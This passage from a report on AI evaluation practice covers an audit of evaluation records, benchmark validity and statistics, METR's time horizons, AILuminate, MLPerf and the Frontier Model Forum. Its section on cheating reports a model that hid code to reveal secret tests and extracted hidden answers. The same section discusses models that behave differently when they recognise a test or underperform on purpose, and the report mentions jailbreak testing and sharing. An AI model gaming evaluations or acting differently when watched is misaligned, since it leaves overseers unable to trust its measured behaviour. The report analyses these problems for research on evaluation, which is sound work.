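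The levels also allow a composite score to be split into its components. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains a mean score of 0.634 and scores on five benchmarks. Evaluation Cards places the five scores, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, next to other organisations' results on the same benchmarks. It displays the mean but leaves it out of overall rankings.

Comparing results depends on recognising when two names refer to the same thing. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks by hand and found that the software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. If two benchmarks are merged by mistake, evaluators can seem to disagree when they ran different tests. If one benchmark is listed as two, results that could be compared are kept apart. The site lists two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from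 Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so these scores may well come from two different models.

### What the June 2026 audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied four checks, which they call signals, to 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped results with the same model, benchmark address and metric into a single entry, which gave 50,461 entries.

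The reproducibility signal checks whether an entry gives enough information for someone else to run the test again. Ordinary tests need only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also need the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. An entry gets a warning if any of these is missing, and 48,698 entries (96.5%) got one. The answer length was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and limits were missing from every entry for agents. An entry can pass without a random seed or any hardware details, so some of the remaining 3.5% may also be impossible to repeat exactly.

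Completeness is the average over 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results, such as its goals, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three filled fields out of 28. The score largely reflects whether the coalition had a benchmark card, which it did for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper could still score 11% because the system had no card for it. A high score does not show that a benchmark is good, since completeness measures only how many fields are filled. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will advertise high scores as proof of quality.

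Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results reported by only one party, so nearly all published scores lack a second party's result to compare them with. Scores reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety is encouraging, but it covers only published results.

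The comparability signal applies when an entry has more than one score. It gives a warning if

(highest score − lowest score) / (metric's maximum − metric's minimum) > 0.05.

For the Kimi model above, a second score of 0.88 would pass and 0.90 would trigger the warning. The audit gives two very different figures for how often parties disagree by this much:

| What the audit counted | Total | Over the threshold | Share |
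|---|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with more than one party | about 900 | about 65 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

Reuel and colleagues present the 7.2% and 51.9% figures as equivalent, but they measure different things. Two parties can report on the same model and benchmark but use different metrics or different parts of the test. Such model-benchmark pairs can't show a disagreement, yet they still count in the total of about 900. Since there are only 181 groups of comparable scores, most of the 900 pairs must be of this kind. The 7.2% therefore understates how often evaluators disagree when they measure the same thing. The 51.9% is a closer estimate of that rate, but it comes from a small, non-random set of cases, and mistaken names may have inflated it.

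The 5% threshold is the same for tests of every size. On a 30-question test, two answers that change between runs are enough to exceed it. A four-point gap on a 5,000-question test would almost certainly be real, but it would get no warning.

### What a missing field means

A score with no recorded temperature may still be accurate, but others cannot check it properly without that setting. The 96.5% figure therefore does not measure how many scores are false.

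Some of the missing settings may also have been recorded originally but lost when the results were collected. HELM's detailed logs include the temperature and answer length, and its converter reads them. But the GPT-4o record described above came from a leaderboard summary file, and it lists even the HELM version as "unknown". Developers sometimes explain their set-up in prose, as Anthropic did for its tools and number of trials on SWE-bench, and a program that collects scores from tables can miss such details.

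Loss in collection can't be the whole explanation, though. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers about systems built from language models and found that 75% lacked information on how the researchers had controlled randomness, and 61% lacked records of intermediate steps. They looked for different items in a much smaller sample, but they also found that researchers routinely leave out what others would need to repeat the work.

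### Community Evals

Better records help little if nobody sees them, and people choosing an open model usually look at its Hugging Face page. In February 2026, Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which shows scores from many sources on those pages. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), a benchmark's builder registers it with a file in Inspect's format that specifies how to run the test. Hugging Face then collects scores for that benchmark from model pages and displays them as a leaderboard.

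Anyone can propose a score for any model on Hugging Face. The site's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes badges that mark a result as, for example, verified or provided by the community. Submissions have a public version history, so other users can see when a score changed.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to share a result on both the Every Eval Ever database and Hugging Face. A converter takes a record from the database, writes the short file that Hugging Face needs, and adds a link back to the full record. Before submitting the file, the converter checks the model's page for existing scores and reports any that conflict. It supports four benchmarks so far.

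Community Evals has three weaknesses as a way of improving reporting. First, the only required fields are the dataset, the task and the score, and the link to the full record is optional. Since the file sits on a model's page, a result can still consist of just a model, a benchmark and a score. Second, the model's author can reject proposed scores or hide them on the model's page, so the party with the most to lose from a bad result has some control over whether readers see it. Third, the system works best for open models. A closed model normally has no such page, and the converter sets aside any model that it can't find on the site.

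### Have developers changed what they report?

The people behind these projects expect reporting to improve. "Once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift," Jan Batzner, who co-leads the database project, said in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The EvalEval Coalition also appeals to developers' self-interest, noting in its guide for them that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of the set-up, so even modest disclosure stands out.

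The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live overview, puts the share of entries with at least one undisclosed setting at 78%, down from 96.5% in the audit. The drop may not reflect better disclosure by developers, because the number of entries had grown to 134,652, and a few new contributors with thorough logs could account for much of the change. The coalition has also changed the list of settings, which now includes the reasoning budget, the number of attempts and the version of the harness, according to its *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Showing that developers had changed would require tracking the same companies over time with the same list, and Reuel and colleagues name this kind of tracking as future work.

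The largest developers show little sign of having adopted the format themselves. In May 2026, the database listed Google DeepMind as the source of 108 of its about 228,000 results and did not list OpenAI or Anthropic among its 27 sources. Scores for their models do appear, mostly because other people copied them from papers and leaderboards or ran the tests independently.

The audit directly compares developers and outsiders on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had published results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Weak norms seem to explain these omissions better than bad incentives do, although the difference is in the direction one would expect if developers were hiding something. The outsiders also left out most of the settings, and they had much less to gain from doing so. Writing down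 a temperature takes little effort and reveals no trade secret. Secrecy is a more plausible motive for withholding the instructions and tools that a company gives its agents, because these are more valuable.

Government testing bodies have also begun to ask for better reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of these bodies, advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it.

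A shared format makes missing information visible but doesn't require anyone to supply it. Contributors themselves state whether a result is first-party or third-party. The format also can't produce a second evaluator for the 98.2% of pairs that have only one, which would take money and, for some tests, access to the model. It can't reveal tests that a developer ran but didn't publish, either. If a company withholds a safety result it dislikes, the space for that score is empty, just as it would be if nobody had run the test.

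## Do evaluations measure what they claim to measure?

Even a fully documented score can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing or has too few questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how the builders of 445 language-model benchmarks dealt with these problems.

### How builders justify their benchmarks

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened them for papers that introduced a suitable test, and 522 passed. Its choices had agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 50 papers. Then 29 experts reviewed the 522 and kept 445.

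For each paper, an expert recorded what the builders wanted to measure, the task they chose, the scoring rule and the claims they made. For example, GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. The team had 46 of the papers coded twice. Agreement averaged 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

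| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the property it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Bean and colleagues considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, because concepts like "harmlessness" have many possible meanings. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

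The choice of questions can also be a problem. In 12.3% of cases, the builders took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with the AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students sit it without calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, where language models make more mistakes.

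Sometimes a test is sound but people draw too broad a conclusion from it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised its scores. They are more cautious about treating those scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard criteria. If MATH, FrontierMath and the AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). The second criterion is hard to meet because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*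 (2026) adapts both criteria to examine 56 benchmarks.

All 445 papers went through peer review at a conference, so the percentages leave out benchmarks that companies release themselves, where practice could be better or worse.

### When a gap between two models means nothing

The standard error calculated for SWE-bench Verified comes from a general formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of *n* questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose that model A gets 216 of 300 questions right (72%) and model B gets 204 right (68%). The standard errors are about 2.6 and 2.7 points. If the models had answered separate random sets of questions, the standard error of the 4-point gap would be √(2.6² + 2.7²), or 3.7 points, and its 95% margin of error would be 7.3 points either way.

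The results are compatible with anything from A being 11 points better to B being 3 points better. Two equally good models would score at least 4 points apart in over a quarter of such comparisons. Detecting a true 4-point gap four times out of five would take about 2,000 questions for each model.

Testing both models on the same questions usually helps, because a hard question is hard for both of them. In a paired comparison, the questions that both models got right or both got wrong drop out. Only *b*, the number that A alone got right, and *c*, the number that B alone got right, matter. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Here are three ways in which A could score 72% and B 68% on the same 300 questions:

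| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.5 points | 2.7 |
| 36 | 24 | 2.6 points | 1.6 |
| 69 | 57 | 3.7 points | 1.1 |

By convention, a gap counts as evidence only if it is at least about twice its standard error. A's lead meets this threshold in the first row but not in the other two, although the published scores would be identical in all three. Readers need the question-by-question results to tell these cases apart.

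These formulas also assume that questions are independent, which is wrong when they come in clusters. In a reading test with five questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. If each cluster has *m* questions and the correlation within clusters is *ρ*, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 60 passages, five questions each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 300 questions then provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error of A's score rises from 2.6 to 4.5 points.

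METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses both methods. METR estimates uncertainty by recalculating its results on many random resamples of its data, resampling whole families of related tasks as well as single tasks and runs. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it also compared five models' scores on the same tasks under both systems. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them better.

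NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrates a more elaborate method in its report AI 800-3, using 22 models and three benchmarks. The method, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates how hard each question is and how good each model is. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool and estimates accuracy on that pool. NIST found that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

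Eighty-four percent of the papers had no statistical analysis. Difficulty can't explain this, since the simplest standard error needs only a score and the number of questions. Habit seems the most likely reason, though benchmark builders may also be reluctant to point out that their benchmark can't distinguish between the top models.

### What the written standards ask for

Developers test whether their models could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but they often publish too little for outsiders to judge the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting these tests. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting that its creators consider exemplary. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*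 (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Those reports came out before the standard, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether it has changed reporting.

NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers more of the process, from setting an objective and choosing benchmarks to running the evaluation and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared, but NAAIMES (2026), the international testing network, already refers evaluators to the draft for guidance on testing agents. In November, NIST asked for comments on a further draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where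 "SI" stands for superintelligence and "uplift" means the extra ability that people gain from a system.

Preregistration means publishing the question, the method and the planned analysis before seeing any results. In an AI evaluation, a developer could commit in advance to the tasks, the model version and the number of trials. Readers would then notice if the developer dropped tasks on which the model did poorly in a first run. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in the reporting framework behind Evaluation Cards. But the cards have no fields for commitments made before a run, because published material seldom contains them, and Reuel and colleagues leave these to separate preregistration systems.

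A rigid plan also works poorly for new models, because evaluators often have to adjust the scaffold before a model works properly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a sensible compromise, in which METR adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks and then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. This reduces the risk of tuning the scaffold to the test, even without a public plan.

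| Standard | What it applies to | When evaluators use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | New benchmarks | While building the test | Published 2025, voluntary |
| Preregistration | Any planned evaluation | Before the first run | Recommended in the Evaluation Cards framework |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | From choosing the test to reporting it | Draft, voluntary |
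| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests | When writing the report | Version 1, voluntary |

Reuel and colleagues also reviewed 52 papers from 2020 to 2025, selected from 748 candidates, that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards. Two reviewers independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations, with high agreement. The recommendations were mostly for better disclosure and less often for better execution.

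That emphasis is understandable, because anyone can see whether a report states the number of trials, while judging whether the trials were any good takes expertise and often access. But a developer could disclose every setting of a 300-question test and still advertise a meaningless 4-point lead. Disclosure is also usually incomplete, with settings missing from 96.5% of audited entries. According to Reuel and colleagues, evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that involves filling in new forms by hand, which suggests that another voluntary checklist will have limited effect unless software completes most of it.

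### Benchmarks that models outgrow

Good practice doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the differences between their scores come mostly from chance and faulty questions. METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it still ran into this problem.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

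P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, so it isn't the length of time for which a model can work. Nor does it mean that a model succeeds half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

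To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, very different values of *h* fit the data about equally well. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

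The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. With the enlarged task suite, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, examined how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. METR's chart is therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about what a given model can do. Even the speed could be wrong if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

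### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people much longer, and open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, to METR's measurements (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

AI systems kept improving on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the length of tasks AI systems could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. At this rate, doubling the length of the longest tasks in an evaluation suite keeps it useful for less than four more months.

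Timing people on such tasks is also slow and expensive. Having three people each attempt 30 week-long tasks would take 90 working weeks, and some attempts would fail. METR relied mostly on estimated times for the new suite, so its figures for the strongest models are less well supported than its older figures.

Judgment is even harder to score. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. None was good enough to use. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, received a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few tasks of this kind to show much about how fast models are improving at them. Faisal reports that Matt Putz of METR considers such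 work hard to study and even harder to quantify.

Scores on checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR had found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

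*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between benchmark results and performance at work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores to the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, and got a length 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam started from an extrapolation rather than METR's direct measurements, and critics suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to noise, and METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

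### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so no single figure described the model well.

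Unlike cheating, which leaves traces in the logs, a model's recognising a test and behaving differently may leave none. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, but they can also recognise one without mentioning it.

Larger samples don't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 2% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.2%. With 10,000 trials, the standard error would be only 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate would still be a tenth of the true rate. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that deliberately underperforms would also appear safer than it is.

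The Evaluation Cards framework lists a model's awareness that it is being tested among the issues to address before an evaluation starts. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and search the logs for signs of this awareness, but if they find none, they still don't know whether the model behaved as it would in ordinary use.

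## How are evaluation coalitions built, and what have they produced?

A file format or a reporting standard is only useful if competing organisations adopt it, and several coalitions have formed to get them to agree. Three of them bring together quite different people. The EvalEval Coalition, which built Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, consists mostly of researchers. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities, best known for speed tests of AI hardware. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large American AI developers. (Outside evaluators have their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum.)

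| | EvalEval Coalition | MLCommons | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Researchers at Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI | The companies and universities behind the MLPerf speed tests | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Who takes part | Researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, and some with no affiliation | Companies, universities and individual experts | Developers that meet the entry criteria |
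| Who pays | The hosts employ several of the organisers | Members and sponsors | Members, through fees |
| Who decides | Three working groups | Working groups for each family of tests | A board of members' representatives |
| Main products | Result formats, a database, studies of evaluation practice | MLPerf, AILuminate | Reports, an information-sharing agreement, research grants |

### EvalEval and the study of social impacts

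The EvalEval Coalition's early work was a framework for categorizing the social impacts of generative AI, which it refined in a series of workshops and published as a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook on Generative AI*. Its current projects began at a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By mid-2025 members were studying how benchmarks become saturated, designing Evaluation Cards and preparing tutorials for EleutherAI's harness.

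*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used the framework to find out who reports on each of seven categories: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Its 35 co-authors collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties.

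They then scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the category, 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. This comparison favors third parties because the researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations in each category and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly every paper in the sample contained detailed information. They counted developers' release reports whether or not the reports mentioned the category. The scores also measure detail rather than quality.

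The change over time is better evidence. Four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental cost, and eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Different companies released models in the two periods, but reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests well for its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

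Reuel and colleagues conducted ten interviews with people at AI developers. One person said that "the environment has become a touchy subject", so companies report nothing. Another said that social impact evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". These companies knew how to report energy use before they stopped doing so, so incentives can explain the decline, but missing tools or methods can't.

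A lack of methods better explains why only 15 of the 186 release reports covered labelling and moderation work. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because only the developer knows how many labellers it hired and in which countries. Outsiders can't fully assess environmental impact either. One interviewee complained that some data-centre operators won't even reveal a zip code, which is needed to estimate emissions from the local electricity supply.

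EvalEval's own hosts scored poorly, with Hugging Face averaging 0.43 and EleutherAI 0.61, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 1.30 for Google. The researchers disclosed that some coalition members had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and they applied the same procedure to all the material. The result shows that a coalition can criticise its members, although it probably helps that neither host relies on selling models for income.

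Use of EvalEval's products is uneven. Its database shows that the coalition has succeeded where volunteers could do the work, but has had much less success where it needed information from large developers.

### MLPerf: letting competitors check each other

Engineers at companies including Google and Baidu started MLPerf in 2018 with researchers from several American universities, and MLCommons was set up two years later to run it. The founders wanted to keep chip makers from making their products look fast by choosing a convenient model or accepting less accurate answers.

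MLPerf's rules remove most of these choices. For each test, a working group picks the model, the dataset and the accuracy a system must reach. Companies then run the test on their own machines, where a standard program sends the requests and times the answers. In the "closed" division they must use an equivalent model, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that drives it. In the "open" division they may change the model.

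Companies submit their code and logs to MLCommons along with their scores. Before MLCommons publishes the results, the companies in that round can inspect each other's entries and object. Extra tests check for shortcuts, for example by repeating a request to see whether the system has stored the answer. An auditor can examine selected entries in more depth.

This is still first-party testing, but competitors check the results, and they have the expertise and the motive to find mistakes. MLPerf therefore gets useful scrutiny from the commercial rivalry that distorts many other benchmarks. It also needs fewer outside experts than it would if MLCommons had to rerun every test.

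Chip makers use MLPerf results in their marketing. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported nearly 2.5 million tokens per second for the DeepSeek-R1 model in the "offline" scenario, where all requests are available at once, and about 250,000 in the "interactive" scenario, where users need quick answers. It listed the MLPerf entry numbers for these figures so that customers can look them up. Without agreed scenarios, a company could advertise only the higher figure.

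Its rival AMD also takes part and has promoted MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test that measures performance from the perspective of a company selling an AI service (AMD, 2026). Few other evaluation projects have persuaded direct competitors to quote results from the same test.

MLPerf had an easier subject than most evaluators do, though, because it measures time, and its members agree on how to do that even when they argue about which model to run.

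### AILuminate: carrying the rules over to safety

MLCommons tried to repeat this success with AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that it launched in December 2024. MLCommons founder Peter Mattson argued at the time that companies were building AI into products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) calls the test the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind and describes an open development process. The working group includes participants from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

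The test covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and breaches of privacy. For each language, MLCommons wrote 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 that it keeps secret for the official test. Each exchange is limited to one prompt and one answer, so the test excludes harms that develop over a long conversation. MLCommons left out bias for the same reason.

There are too many answers to read by hand for every system, so an ensemble of AI models, which MLCommons tuned for the purpose, decides whether each answer violates the standard. A system's grade depends mainly on how its number of violations compares with that of a reference system. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference system gives 240 violating answers to 12,000 prompts.

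| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Fewer than 120 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

Grades are easier for a buyer to understand than percentages, but "Good" here means roughly "as safe as the reference system", so a good grade isn't very reassuring if the reference is weak. In the example, a system graded "Very Good" could give a harmful answer to almost one prompt in a hundred.

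Mistakes by the scoring models can also change a grade. Suppose they wrongly flag 0.5% of safe answers, which adds about 60 violations to each system's total in this example. A system with 100 real violations should be "Very Good", because the reference has 240. But the recorded totals would be 160 and 300, a ratio of 0.53, so the system would drop to "Good". No system could be "Excellent", because the false alarms alone would exceed the limit for that grade.

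The scale also counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade. That is a serious weakness for a company using the grade to choose a product.

The grades available for the finished test identify systems by name. MLCommons has been more cautious with a newer test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The draft version compares a model's safety in normal use with its safety under attack. Under its policy for unfinished benchmarks, MLCommons tested only open-weight models and removed their names from the report.

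Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey, used both sets of results. Several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but safety fell under attack for every model tested. Withholding company names from the results of an unfinished test is reasonable, but it meant that buyers could see which models did well in ordinary use but not which ones failed under attack.

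AILuminate has kept growing. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the project has tested 109 models with nearly 60,000 prompts. It has workstreams on agents and images, and partnerships with a foundation owned by a Singaporean government agency and with India's technology trade association. MLCommons welcomes more funding for the project.

Testing 109 models is a substantial effort, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a product because of the grades. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines five tests. None of them come from AILuminate, which suggests that AILuminate hasn't become the default safety test. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both have people in AILuminate's working group, helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index. Unlike AILuminate, Artificial Analysis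 also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so that a model can't get the best score by refusing everything.

MLPerf's success probably depended on conditions that AILuminate lacks. Customers clearly value faster chips, and competitors can spot an implausible speed. AILuminate grades safety, but people disagree about what a safe answer is, and a developer gains little from proving that a rival deserved "Good" instead of "Very Good".

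### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes most universities and outside evaluators. According to the Forum's *Membership*, it must also have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release, support third-party evaluations and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

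Members have nearly complete control of the Frontier Model Forum. They pay the fees, and their representatives make up the board. Most of the six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy or public affairs at their companies. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised at the launch to create an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". But the description of governance in the Forum's *Our mission* mentions only an executive director and the board of members' representatives.

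The Forum mainly writes and brings people together. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. By July 2026 it had published 18 short briefs and five technical reports. One brief from 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The distinction is useful because some results could help an attacker, but the companies whose models are being tested shouldn't be the only ones drawing it.

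The technical report on third-party assessment, from August 2025, is probably the Forum's most useful contribution to evaluation. In it, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three reasons for bringing in outsiders:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test, examine whether a quiz about pathogens really measures the ability to build a weapon, or look for gaps in the argument that a model is safe.
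- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim with different methods, which the assessor chooses. This includes deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation** gives the developer skills or staff that it lacks, such as a virologist to help design a test.

These distinctions help readers interpret the common claim that outsiders have tested a model. A company that hired a virologist to write questions has improved its own test, but nobody has checked its conclusions. Rerunning a test can reveal a coding error but not a lack of construct validity. The report also describes practical problems, including a shortage of qualified assessors and the difficulty of comparing their results.

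The same report shows the limits of a forum run by the companies under test. It describes what members do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards". Developers decide when to involve an outsider and how deep the assessment should go, and they should provide "only the minimum information necessary". The Frontier Model Forum allows a sufficiently independent team inside the company to carry out some open-ended assessments. It acknowledges that members take different approaches but doesn't identify which company does what, so readers can't tell whose practice is weakest.

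Members have more reason to cooperate on threats from outside, because an attack on one company's model may work on another's. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous new capabilities. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't check how complete or useful it has been.

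The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* also presents a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. This is the right test for a shared scale, and companies should wait for the result before comparing ratings.

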